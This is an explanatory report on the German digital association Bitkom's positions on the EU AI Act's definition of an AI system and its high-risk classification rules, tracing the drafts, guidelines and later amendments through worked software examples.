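# Bitkom's positions on the EU AI Act's definition of AI systems and its high-risk classification

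## Bitkom and the rules that decide what the AI Act regulates

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and Bitkom is the trade association of Germany's digital industry. Bitkom lobbied on many parts of the law while the EU institutions negotiated it from 2021 to 2024, but it kept returning to the definition of an "AI system" and the rules that decide which AI systems are "high-risk" and so carry the Act's heaviest duties. These determine whether the maker of a hospital's image archive, an online shop's credit check or a call centre's routing software has to set up a risk management system and write extensive technical documentation.

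Bitkom welcomed the AI Act's "risk-based approach", meaning stricter rules where the risk is greater, in its first paper in August 2021, and still did in July 2023. But it objected to how the Act defined AI systems and which of them it classified as high-risk.

### Members, aims and lobbying money

In its first transparency report, Bitkom (2025) reported 2,286 member companies on 31 December 2024. More than 1,300 were small and mid-sized firms and about 750 were start-ups, and Bitkom says its members also include "nahezu alle Global Player" (almost all global players). Of the member companies, 82.7% were headquartered in Germany, 8.1% in the rest of Europe, 6.3% in the United States and 0.4% in China. Full membership requires a seat or a permanent establishment in Germany, so a foreign group can join through its German branch.

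A later count is nearly the same. In *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, a Bitkom statement to a committee of the German parliament, Pawelczyk (2026) reported more than 2,300 members, 82% of them headquartered in Germany and 7% in the United States. During the negotiations, Bitkom (2022) reported more than 2,700 companies, but only 2,000 of those were direct members, so the association has grown since then.

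These percentages count all companies equally and don't show which have the most influence on a position paper. Each full member has one vote in the general assembly, regardless of its size or fee, and Bitkom says it represents the common interests of the industry, not those of single firms. But Bitkom drafts its papers in more than 100 committees, to which any member may send people. A large company can presumably spare staff for that more easily than a start-up can.

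Bitkom's main stated aim is to make Germany a leading location for digital business. It also wants to speed up the digital transformation of companies and public administration, let the whole of society take part, and strengthen "digital sovereignty", meaning Germany's and Europe's capacity to develop and supply key technologies themselves.

Bitkom is listed in the EU's Transparency Register as 5351830264-31 and in the German lobby register as R000672. According to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), it spent between €5.15 million and €5.16 million on lobbying in 2025 and employed the equivalent of 24.32 full-time lobbyists. For 2022, when the AI Act was under negotiation, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024) lists €4.56 million to €4.57 million. Neither sum is a budget for the AI Act, since the German register concerns lobbying of the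 federal parliament and government, and Bitkom's 2026 entry spans 222 legislative projects, from 6G networks to digital courts. The register has covered the content of lobbying only since June 2024, after the European Parliament had voted on the Act, so it is of little help in tracing whom Bitkom approached during the negotiations.

### How the Act sorts software

A company that wants to know whether its software is high-risk has to work through several questions in order. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the fullest official account of these questions and how they fit together. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

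Under Article 3(1), roughly, software is an AI system only if it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Otherwise the Act does not apply, however important the software is. This excludes a good deal of automated decision-making.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that its provider (the party that develops the system and puts it on the market) describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same program can therefore be high-risk in one use and not in another. The European Commission tries to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service while advertising them. If a provider presents a system as good for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of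 the intended purpose.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in an annex to the Act, or a safety component of such a product, meaning a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an independent body, before it can be sold. The European Commission's official overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

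Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The list includes credit scoring and software that ranks job applicants. However, Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system.

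Either route makes a system high-risk. A system that qualifies under neither may still be covered by other parts of the Act, which bans nine practices, including social scoring, and imposes lighter duties on some less risky systems.

The provider answers all these questions itself, under the supervision of national authorities. This is a large part of why Bitkom insists on clear wording. If a term is vague, the provider has to guess what it means, and it bears the consequences if an authority later disagrees.

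### What follows from a high-risk label

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must manage the system's risks, control data quality and write technical documentation. The system must keep logs automatically, allow human oversight and be suitably accurate and robust. The provider also needs a quality management system and must put the product through a conformity assessment. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has separate duties.

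Bitkom (2021) saw a risk that these duties, with their overlaps and vague terms, would together inhibit the development of high-risk AI in the EU. In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the association wrote that it would be "fatal" to put systems in the high-risk category that do not pose a high risk. But if the category is too narrow, people harmed by the systems left out lose the law's protection. The European Commission justifies the law by pointing out that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, say, a job applicant was unfairly disadvantaged.

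The burden of the high-risk rules can still only be forecast. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days before that date an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI in regulated products, FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, reports a delay from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, no provider has had to comply with the high-risk duties. In the 2026 statement, Pawelczyk cited a Bitkom figure that 93% of companies rate the effort of implementing the Act as rather high or very high. This figure reflects what companies expect or feel about the Act as a whole, so it can't show how much effort the high-risk label alone will require.

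### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU. The European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). Parliament and Council then negotiated a final text with the Commission's help, a process called the trilogue. It ended with a political agreement on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks.

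Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* records 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first substantive amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk duties and changed how they apply to machinery.

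Anyone comparing Bitkom's papers with the adopted Act needs to know that the annex numbers changed during the legislative process. In the 2021 proposal, Annex I listed the programming methods that counted as AI. The legislators later deleted that list, and the list of product safety laws became Annex I.

| Content | 2021 proposal and Bitkom's papers | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques list (methods that counted as AI) | Annex I | Deleted |
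| Product-law annex (EU product safety laws) | Annex II | Annex I |
| List of sensitive uses | Annex III | Annex III |

"Annex I" in a 2022 Bitkom paper is unrelated to "Annex I" in the current law. The adopted text also replaces the term "user", which appears in the proposal and Bitkom's early papers, with "deployer".

### Bitkom's four papers

Bitkom set out its position in four papers. It wrote three of them before either the Council or Parliament had settled its view, when the wording was still fairly open to change.

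In its principles paper of 4 August 2021, Bitkom welcomed the proposal's link to the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the EU's common model for product safety laws, but called the definition of AI "extremely broad". It also asked for a test from the Commission's earlier White Paper on AI, under which a system is high-risk only if both the sector and the intended use involve significant risk.

Bitkom turned those principles into draft amendments in its detailed comments of 4 January 2022. Slovenia's Council presidency had already circulated a compromise text, and Bitkom used that text's definition of AI as a starting point because it preferred it to the Commission's. Bitkom also proposed new wording for Article 6 and a definition of "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

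Six weeks later, on 14 February 2022, Bitkom published *The AI Act* (2022), which applies the proposal to fifteen pieces of software in a table. For each one, the table gives the entry in the techniques list that would make the software AI, the product law or Annex III use that would make it high-risk, and Bitkom's reasons for doubting the result. Eight of the cases are products, of which five are medical tools and three are vehicle components. The other seven are uses from Annex III. The vehicle components fall under Section B of the product-law annex, which covers products that the Act regulates only through changes to their own laws.

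Bitkom had two possible grounds for doubting that a piece of software should be regulated as high-risk AI. The first was that the software was not really AI, because it lacked the traits, such as opacity or autonomous behaviour, that can endanger fundamental rights. One example is a hospital archive that retrieves a patient's earlier scans by looking up the patient's identifier in a database. It would have counted as a "logic-based" AI system and, because it is a medical device, as high-risk. The second ground was that the software was AI but not really risky. One example is a machine-learning tool that helps a power company decide which trees near its lines to trim first. Bitkom conceded that the tool fulfils a safety function, but questioned the high-risk label where the tool only complements existing inspections.

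The table is useful because it applies an abstract text to actual products. It is not a fair sample of what the Act would cover, and Bitkom did not present it as one; it hoped to "start a discussion". The classifications are Bitkom's own reading of the proposal, but the choice of cases is a bigger limitation. Three of the seven Annex III cases concern infrastructure, three concern task allocation and one concerns creditworthiness, so five of the list's eight areas are missing, including policing, migration and education. The table also omits recruitment software, which belongs to the same area as task allocation. Fifteen doubtful cases are good evidence that the 2021 text covered some harmless software, but they do not show how often it would have done so.

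The last and longest paper, dated 13 July 2023, runs to 27 pages. The Commission, Council and Parliament each had a text by then, and Bitkom compared the three versions topic by topic, mostly saying which it preferred and what it wanted removed. Three of its six main demands directly concern the rules that decide what the Act regulates. The first was for a definition that concentrates on methods that learn from data, so that the Act would regulate "what makes AI special". Bitkom also wanted a "significant risk of harm" to become an extra condition for the high-risk label, and the Act to fit existing product and sector laws without duplicate requirements.

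## Which software should count as AI

In 2023, Bitkom asked for a law about software that learns from data. By then, it had made two rather different requests, and the EU institutions had rewritten the definition of an AI system several times.

Under the Commission's 2021 definition, software was an AI system if its developers had used at least one method from the techniques list and if it could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that humans had set. Almost every useful program generates outputs for some human purpose, so the techniques list did nearly all the sorting. It had three groups:

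- machine learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules) and "inference and deductive engines", which draw conclusions from stored facts and rules;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising an estimate as new evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

Bitkom's main objection was that programmers were using many of these methods long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. It wrote in 2023 that the definition would cover a wide range of software "used since decades". Other business associations agreed. BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) called the definition too broad, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *European AI Act* warned that it might retroactively cover existing statistical models, for instance at insurers.

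### Bitkom's changing requests

In August 2021 Bitkom asked the Commission to remove two terms from the list: "inference and deductive engines" and "statistical approaches". This small edit would not have achieved much, because expert systems, Bayesian estimation and the general heading of logic- and knowledge-based approaches would have stayed on the list. Several of the harmless programs that Bitkom later cited as examples would still have counted as AI.

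Five months later, Bitkom tried another approach. Slovenia's Council presidency had kept the list of methods but also required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives "using learning, reasoning or modelling". Bitkom backed this because a program would then have to do something characteristic of AI as well as use a listed method. It was also considering adding the OECD's wording that AI systems "operate with varying levels of autonomy", arguing that potential harm arises when a system acts autonomously.

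A footnote in the same paper, however, supports a wider definition. The Slovenian text still referred to "human-defined" objectives, and Bitkom pointed out that objectives can also come from machines, as when one AI system's predictions become the goal of another. This is a fair technical point, but without the words "human-defined" the definition covers more systems.

By July 2023 Bitkom wanted the law to focus on methods that learn from data, and specified in a footnote that it meant "non-rule based systems". It also asked legislators to align the definition with existing international ones so that companies would have legal certainty, and praised Parliament's text for following the OECD.

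The European Parliament's definition of AI covered any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and can generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for explicit or implicit objectives. It did not mention learning, data or any technique. Taken literally, it was wider than the Commission's definition, since a program no longer had to use a listed method. Bitkom nevertheless read it as narrower, and welcomed Parliament's emphasis on machine learning and the reference in the recitals to AI's "black box" character. But recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, only help to interpret the articles and cannot add conditions to them. Bitkom also warned that the definition left open how much autonomy was enough.

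Perhaps Bitkom wanted the article to use the OECD's wording and the explanations to focus on machine learning. Those positions would be consistent, but rule-based software would then be excluded only in the explanations, which have the least legal force of any part of the law.

### A sensor filter and a gear shift

Two of the fifteen examples in Bitkom's February 2022 table show how much the definition's wording matters. Both are vehicle parts, which the Act covers only indirectly, but the same definition applies to all software.

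The Kalman filter is a standard method for cleaning up noisy sensor readings. It predicts the next value from earlier ones and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In the simplest case:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

Here K is the prediction's variance (a measure of its uncertainty) divided by the sum of the prediction's and the measurement's variances. Suppose the filter predicts that a car is moving at 50 km/h, with a variance of 1, and the sensor reads 54 km/h, with a variance of 3. K is then 1/4, and the new estimate is 51 km/h. As Bitkom stressed, experts define these rules beforehand, and engineers have long used such filters in applications ranging from spacecraft to map services.

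The gear shift software is simpler still. Experts write clearly defined rules for when to change gear, and the program executes them.

Applying the wording of each definition to the two programs gives these results:

| Definition | Kalman filter | Rule-based gear shift |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | AI, as a statistical approach | AI, as an expert system |
| Council, December 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
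| Parliament, June 2023 | AI, on the article's wording | AI, on the article's wording |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Probably not AI | Probably not AI |

The results for the Commission's text come from Bitkom's own classification. The Council deleted the list of techniques and required a system to use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches to infer how to reach its objectives. The Council described machine learning as solving a problem without explicit step-by-step instructions, which would exclude a Kalman filter. But it also gave Bayesian estimation as an example of machine learning, and a Kalman filter is a form of Bayesian estimation.

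The gear shift is also hard to classify. In the Council's view, logic-based systems typically have a separate engine that reasons over a store of knowledge, and the gear shift has none. But the Council also named expert systems, and Bitkom had classified the gear shift as one. In effect, the Council moved much of the deleted list into its recitals, including the "inference and deductive engines" that Bitkom had wanted to remove in 2021.

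Both programs fall under Parliament's wording because each works without human intervention and produces an estimate or decision that affects the car. The adopted Act again requires inference, and its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by humans, so both programs should fall outside its definition.

### The same harm by another method

Critics of a narrow definition argue that the harm to the person affected doesn't depend on the technique used. For example, one agency might decide housing benefit applications with a model trained on past cases, and another with a points table that its officials wrote. A family wrongly rejected by either agency is equally badly off, and may find the points table no easier to challenge than the model if the agency keeps it secret. A definition based on technique regulates only the agency with the trained model. It also gives developers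 a reason to choose the unregulated method, or to train a model and then copy what it has learned into fixed rules.

The European AI Forum, in *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), also called the definition too broad, as Bitkom had done two days earlier. The forum brings together national AI associations, including Germany's KI Bundesverband. But it also wanted the bans and duties to cover "measures having equivalent effect", because a company could otherwise build a prohibited or high-risk application without using any technique that the Act defined as AI. This concern carries some weight because the associations' own members would have to meet the duties. It is still a prediction, since the high-risk duties do not apply yet and there is therefore no record of firms switching methods to avoid them.

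Before the Commission issued its guidelines on the definition, 27 civil society organisations and experts also urged it not to treat systems as out of scope just because they use less complicated algorithms, according to EDRi's *European Commission guidelines on the AI Act implementation must center human rights*. AlgorithmWatch, which published the same demands, was concerned that developers might exploit the definition.

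Bitkom replies that the Act's duties suit only software with "new and different risks". The Commission had justified the law by citing traits such as opacity, and Bitkom argues that a program without those traits does not need special rules. This is persuasive for the gear shift, because rules on training data are pointless for a program that has none, and regulators already approve such software for use on public roads.

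The argument is less persuasive for the housing agency. Logging, human oversight and accuracy requirements would suit a hand-written points table about as well as a trained model. Bitkom's partial answer, given in the context of recruitment, is that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, already protects people from automated decisions. But in the same passage Bitkom asked that AI systems still be allowed to prepare decisions for humans, and much of the software that worries the critics is used to prepare decisions.

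The definition also matters less on its own than either side tends to suggest. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because it does not regulate their uses. A broad definition therefore places little burden on most companies, whereas a narrow one exempts any program that falls outside it, even one that police use to assess suspects. This favours combining a broad definition with a precise list of regulated uses. Bitkom, however, thought the list was also too broad, so it had reason to object to both.

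### What the adopted text excludes

Article 3(1) as adopted closely follows the definition that the OECD revised in November 2023, during the trilogue. An AI system is machine-based, operates with varying levels of autonomy, "may" adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The system's objectives can be explicit or implicit, and no longer have to be "human-defined".

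Bitkom thus got the alignment with the OECD, the reference to autonomy and the change suggested in its footnote, but not a definition limited to learning from data. Recital 12 names logic- and knowledge-based approaches alongside machine learning as techniques that enable inference. It excludes "simpler traditional software systems" and systems that automatically execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". But an expert system also consists largely of rules that people wrote, so recital 12 seems both to include and to exclude it.

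The Commission tried to clarify this in non-binding guidelines. It released them on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply (European Commission, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025). The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025), is dated 29 July 2025.

The guidelines set a low bar for autonomy. A system counts as autonomous if it can generate an output that no human has exactly specified, even if a person has to type in the input. An expert system that makes recommendations to its user qualifies. Bitkom had hoped that the autonomy criterion would help single out risky systems, but as the guidelines interpret it, it excludes very little, so whether software counts as AI depends almost entirely on the inference criterion.

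The European Commission places four groups of systems outside the definition, although some of them can infer "in a narrow manner":

- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as a machine-learning model that speeds up an established weather simulation;
- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database or drawing charts of sales;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that assesses positions without having learned from data;
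- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

Two of Bitkom's radiology examples now appear to fall outside the definition of AI. The hospital archive only queries a database, which is basic data processing, and the reporting software only copies a doctor's findings into a preset template. The gear shift also follows fixed instructions. The Kalman filter fits the four groups less exactly, but it is a well-established method with preset equations, and the Commission accepts long use as an indication that a system does no more than basic data processing. Bitkom makes a similar argument about software "used since decades".

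The Commission's guidelines are less favourable to another of Bitkom's medical examples, software that calculates a patient's risk of a disease from laboratory values or works out a treatment recommendation for a doctor to review. Bitkom noted that such systems have been on the market since the late 1970s. But the Commission calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a "prominent example" of AI. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining why these fall outside the definition, so a manufacturer of decision-support software could cite either passage.

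Lawyers and industry both complained about this sort of inconsistency. Data Protection Report, in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), found that the guidelines had worsened the contradiction in recital 12 over human-defined rules. Conventus Law, in *EU*, objected that "logic-based" means little because all computer programs use logic. Germany's electrical and digital industry association, ZVEI (2025), still considered the guidelines too vague for industrial use.

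The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disputed this reasoning in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), arguing that how long a system has been in use should be irrelevant. That seems right as a reading of the Act, since a program's age has no bearing on whether it infers. Engineers do learn from long use how a method tends to fail, but that is a reason to regulate the method lightly rather than to exclude it from the definition of AI.

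### Logistic regression and the banks

Logistic regression, which banks have used for decades to score borrowers, is the hardest case to classify. It adds up factors such as income and debt, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the sum *s* into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A computer estimates the weights from past loans.

Bitkom's arguments support both counting the method as AI and excluding it. The method learns from data, so it falls within the definition that Bitkom wanted in 2023. But it is old and fairly transparent, so it lacks the "new and different risks" that Bitkom thought the Act should address. Whether it counts matters in practice because credit scoring is on the Annex III list.

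The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Banks take this to mean that regression is not AI. ICCL argues that the exclusion covers regression only when it is used to improve an optimisation, and that a regression model which helps decide who receives public benefits is an AI system. The context supports ICCL, because the passage comes under a heading on improving mathematical optimisation and its examples are weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, not decisions about people.

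The dispute resumed in April 2026, when the German Banking Industry Committee reported in *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) that there were indications the AI Office, the Commission body that implements the Act, might extend the definition to common statistical methods. On behalf of around 2,500 banks and insurers, the committee asked the Commission to confirm that stand-alone logistic regression, similar linear models and other established statistical methods are not AI. It also cited classical expert systems, such as those in health insurance, as an example of software outside the definition, although the guidelines name expert systems as an AI technique.

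The committee proposed assessing how a whole system works and counting it as AI if adaptive, data-driven or not fully traceable mechanisms materially shape its decisions. A regression model with a few stable factors would not count, but the same model could if it were part of a system that regularly retrains itself and generates its own factors. This is more sensible than classifying software by the name of its method. But the weights of a stand-alone regression also come from data, so the "data-driven" criterion doesn't exclude it as clearly as the committee suggests. The committee has a stronger argument when it points out that auditors can trace the effect of each factor and that financial rules already require validation and monitoring. These are reasons to spare such models extra duties, but they don't settle whether the models infer.

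Bitkom seems to have stopped asking for a new definition. Its *AI Act Simplification* (2025) proposes nine chapters of changes to the Act, but none would amend the definition in Article 3(1). Bitkom has continued to lobby on how the authorities interpret the law. Its German lobby register entry, *Konkretisierung des AI Acts auf EU-Ebene* (2024), current as of June 2026, lists work on practical guidelines for interpreting the Act and on clarifying it for the financial sector.

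## The list of high-risk uses and the filter for significant risk

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, an AI system was high-risk if its intended purpose matched an entry on the Annex III list. The relevant article stated, without exceptions, that listed systems "shall also be considered high-risk", so a provider could not avoid the classification by arguing that its product was harmless. Bitkom spent the next two years asking for a way to do so.

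Bitkom based its proposed filter on the two-part test in the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which required significant risk in both the sector and the intended use. Under that test, software for scheduling hospital appointments could avoid being classified as high-risk even though health care is a risky sector. The Commission could have replied that Annex III already limits each area to particular uses, such as credit scoring rather than all of banking. Bitkom wanted each system within those uses to be assessed for significant risk as well.

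In January 2022 Bitkom proposed two amendments to achieve this. One would have defined risk as probability combined with severity. The other would have limited Article 6(2) to listed systems "that pose a risk of harm" to health and safety, or a risk of adverse impact on fundamental rights. Bitkom took this wording from Article 7, which sets the conditions for adding new uses to the list.

Bitkom's amendments were weaker than the idea behind them. Its definition lists factors to weigh but sets no threshold, and its version of Article 6(2) refers to "a risk" rather than a significant risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of minor harm is a risk, so a strict authority could have kept nearly every listed system in the high-risk class.

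### From "purely accessory" to four conditions

The Council and Parliament each added a filter. The Council's was based on how much an AI system's output contributes to a decision, and Parliament's on how much harm the system could do.

| Text | When a listed system is not high-risk | Check on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Never | Not needed |
| Council, 2022 | Its output is "purely accessory" to an action or decision, and so unlikely to pose a significant risk | The Commission specifies the cases within a year of the Act's entry into force |
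| Parliament, 2023 | It poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights (for infrastructure, also the environment) | The provider notifies an authority, which has three months to object; fines for misclassification |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | It meets one of four conditions and does not profile people | The provider documents its reasons and registers the system; fines for evasion |

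Bitkom welcomed both filters but preferred Parliament's. It thought "significant risk" expressed more clearly what the Council had meant by "purely accessory", and it liked the link to the definition of risk in product safety law, which it had requested from the start. It admitted that much would depend on how authorities interpreted "significant", and wanted early guidance from the Commission.

Parliament's test also suited Bitkom's examples better. In one, an online shop's software decides which customers may pay by invoice. The software makes the decision, so its output isn't merely accessory to that decision. But a customer who has to pay by card instead suffers little harm, and only Parliament's test would have let the provider rely on that.

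Article 6(3) of the adopted Act borrows Parliament's phrase, "significant risk of harm", but in substance it is closer to the Council's filter. A listed system escapes the high-risk label if it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improves the result of completed human work, such as the wording of a manager's finished promotion report;
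- detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- prepares an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

In its draft guidelines on these rules, published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission treats the four conditions as exhaustive, wants authorities to interpret them narrowly, and allows no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. Data Protection Report's legal analysis *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) also concludes that there appears to be no general exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. If that reading is correct, the Act contains the wording Bitkom wanted but not a separate test for significant risk.

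A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the filter's four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks a company's hiring decisions for inconsistencies. Such a tool would normally qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

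A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by requiring a human to approve the output. Splitting a product into modules that look harmless individually does not avoid it either, because the Commission assesses the combined system.

In places, though, the draft's exemptions are quite broad. It exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, provided that the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. But a summary can influence a decision by leaving something out, and a busy official may not notice. This exemption seems hard to reconcile with a narrow reading of the conditions.

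The guidelines may still change. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the European Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* found no formal timetable. The May draft appears to be the latest version as of early December 2026. The Act also empowers the Commission to change the four conditions and the Annex III list themselves by delegated act, without a full legislative procedure.

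### A call from a German number

Bitkom's 2022 table includes the example of a call centre tool that sends calls from German numbers to agents who speak German. Bitkom did not think this tool posed the level of risk the Act was supposed to address.

Under the 2021 proposal, the employment entry in Annex III covered AI for "task allocation", so a tool that assigned calls to agents was high-risk.

By 2023, Parliament's version of the entry referred to allocating tasks by "personal traits or characteristics", and Bitkom was concerned that this could include language skills. If it did, the provider would need the filter to avoid high-risk classification. Bitkom expected both the Council's and Parliament's versions of the filter to help, but the Council's may not, because the tool assigns the call itself instead of advising a supervisor. That is hard to describe as "purely accessory", even if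 the consequences are trivial.

Parliament's filter would have worked better. If the tool makes a mistake, the caller waits to be transferred and the agent loses a minute or two. The provider could reasonably have called this risk insignificant, but would have had to notify an authority.

Under the adopted Act, the tool probably doesn't need the filter. The entry covers task allocation based on "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude allocation by neutral criteria that the job requires, such as a forklift permit. Speaking the caller's language seems to be a similar criterion. However, it must not be a proxy for nationality or ethnicity, so the tool should use an agent's tested language ability, not their passport or surname.

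The tool becomes high-risk if it also favours agents with good customer ratings or fast response times, because it then allocates work based on behaviour. The filter would not exempt it, because rating people in this way is profiling. If the tool detects anger in the caller's voice to decide when to bring in a human agent, it falls under a different entry, on emotion recognition.

### Other entries that Bitkom wanted to limit

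Bitkom also asked for changes to the list itself. On employment, it argued in 2023 that most workplace AI concerns general processes rather than individuals, and that performance tools should be high-risk only if they monitor employees. Parliament had limited the entry on managing workers to systems that "materially influence" decisions, and Bitkom wanted the same limit for recruitment. It considered a general high-risk label for recruitment software inappropriate because AI could help with the shortage of skilled workers.

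Companies can still use AI for this, but the label means they must meet the high-risk duties. Material influence did become part of the general filter in Article 6(3). This probably won't help recruitment software much, since the European Commission does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific recommendation on a case as a preparatory task. Software that ranks applicants therefore stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Bitkom's truck-routing example has a stronger case, because the Commission would generally exclude systems that assign work by distance to the delivery location.

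On biometrics, Bitkom opposed Parliament's plan to add systems that infer personal characteristics to the high-risk list. It supported exempting identity verification, and wanted the exemption to cover systems that compare several people's data with a database. The adopted Act exempts verification. The Commission's draft also excludes a face scanner at the entrance to a power plant that compares each visitor with a database of authorised people, which is part of what Bitkom had asked for.

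The emotion-recognition entry is still in dispute. In 2025, Bitkom called it too broad and suggested using the definition of biometric data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This would narrow the entry considerably, because data are biometric under the GDPR only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification, a condition the legislators left out of the AI Act. A call centre tool that detects anger in a voice without identifying the speaker would no longer be covered. The European Commission says that identification doesn't matter for such a tool, and justifies the entry by citing serious doubts about whether AI can recognise emotions reliably across cultures and situations.

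Bitkom has a better case against some of the Commission's other examples. The draft classifies a smartwatch that tells only its wearer that they seem sad as high-risk, along with software that measures players' excitement to improve a video game. These tools may be unreliable and intrusive, but their mistakes are much less serious than those of a police camera that flags someone as aggressive, which is on the same list.

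The online shop from Bitkom's table is harder to classify. Bitkom argued that the seller bears most of the risk of selling on credit, and that customers lose only some convenience as long as the shop still serves them. The filter can't exempt the shop on this ground, because evaluating a customer's reliability is profiling. But the European Commission limits the credit entry to "essential" services, which might exclude the shop. The Commission counts loans and credit as essential in general but travel loans and premium credit cards as non-essential, and doesn't mention paying for online purchases by invoice. A shop could also avoid the entry if its software mainly detects fraud, because the Act exempts fraud detection.

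The draft gives Bitkom less of what it wanted on infrastructure. Bitkom had questioned the high-risk label for software that predicts which parts of a power network will fail. The Commission counts such software as a safety component if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. But it also tells providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, which supports Bitkom's point about the tree-trimming tool that only complements existing inspections. The entry also applies only to operators that a member state has designated as critical.

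### Who checks the provider's judgement

The main objection to a filter is that providers judge their own products. A provider that considers its system exempt avoids the high-risk duties and also frees its customers from the deployer's duties. The job applicants or benefit claimants affected have no say in that decision and may never find out about it. Even an honest provider can easily read a vague condition in its own favour.

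Parliament's solution was to involve the authorities before a system went on sale. Bitkom rejected this "obligatory suspensory notification regime", which it understood to mean that providers would have to wait at least three months. It argued that the wait would make innovation slower and more expensive and would not suit agile development, in which teams release and revise software in short cycles. Bitkom also found it unclear what would happen if an overworked authority failed to reply. It proposed making notification voluntary, so that companies could get guidance in unclear cases.

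A voluntary system would help careful companies that are unsure about the rules. It would do little about the companies that worry critics, because a provider that expects an unwelcome answer would not ask. Bitkom's objection to the delay is reasonable, but it doesn't show that authorities need no information.

As a compromise, the adopted Act lets a provider decide without anyone's approval that a listed system is not high-risk. Before selling the system, the provider must write down why it is on the list, which of the four conditions it meets and why it does not profile people, and must register it in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment at any time, re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

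In 2025, Bitkom asked the EU to delete the database and the duty to register in it, for both high-risk and exempt systems. It argued that registering a system in a high-risk database after establishing that it was not high-risk was confusing, and that providers should only have to keep their assessment and show it to authorities on request. It also warned that a central record of sensitive AI uses would be valuable to attackers, even if parts of it were not public.

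The security concern is plausible for power grids or policing, but it justifies protecting those entries, not abolishing the register for recruitment software. Keeping the assessment on file is also a weak substitute, because an authority can only request a file if it knows that the system exists. Without notification or registration, it would often have to rely on complaints to find wrongly exempted systems, and people rarely complain about software they don't know about.

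Lawmakers did not adopt Bitkom's position on registration. Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the Digital Omnibus deal reached in May kept registration even for systems that providers consider exempt. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists the resulting law as in force since 27 July 2026 and files it under registration requirements.

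### How many systems are high-risk?

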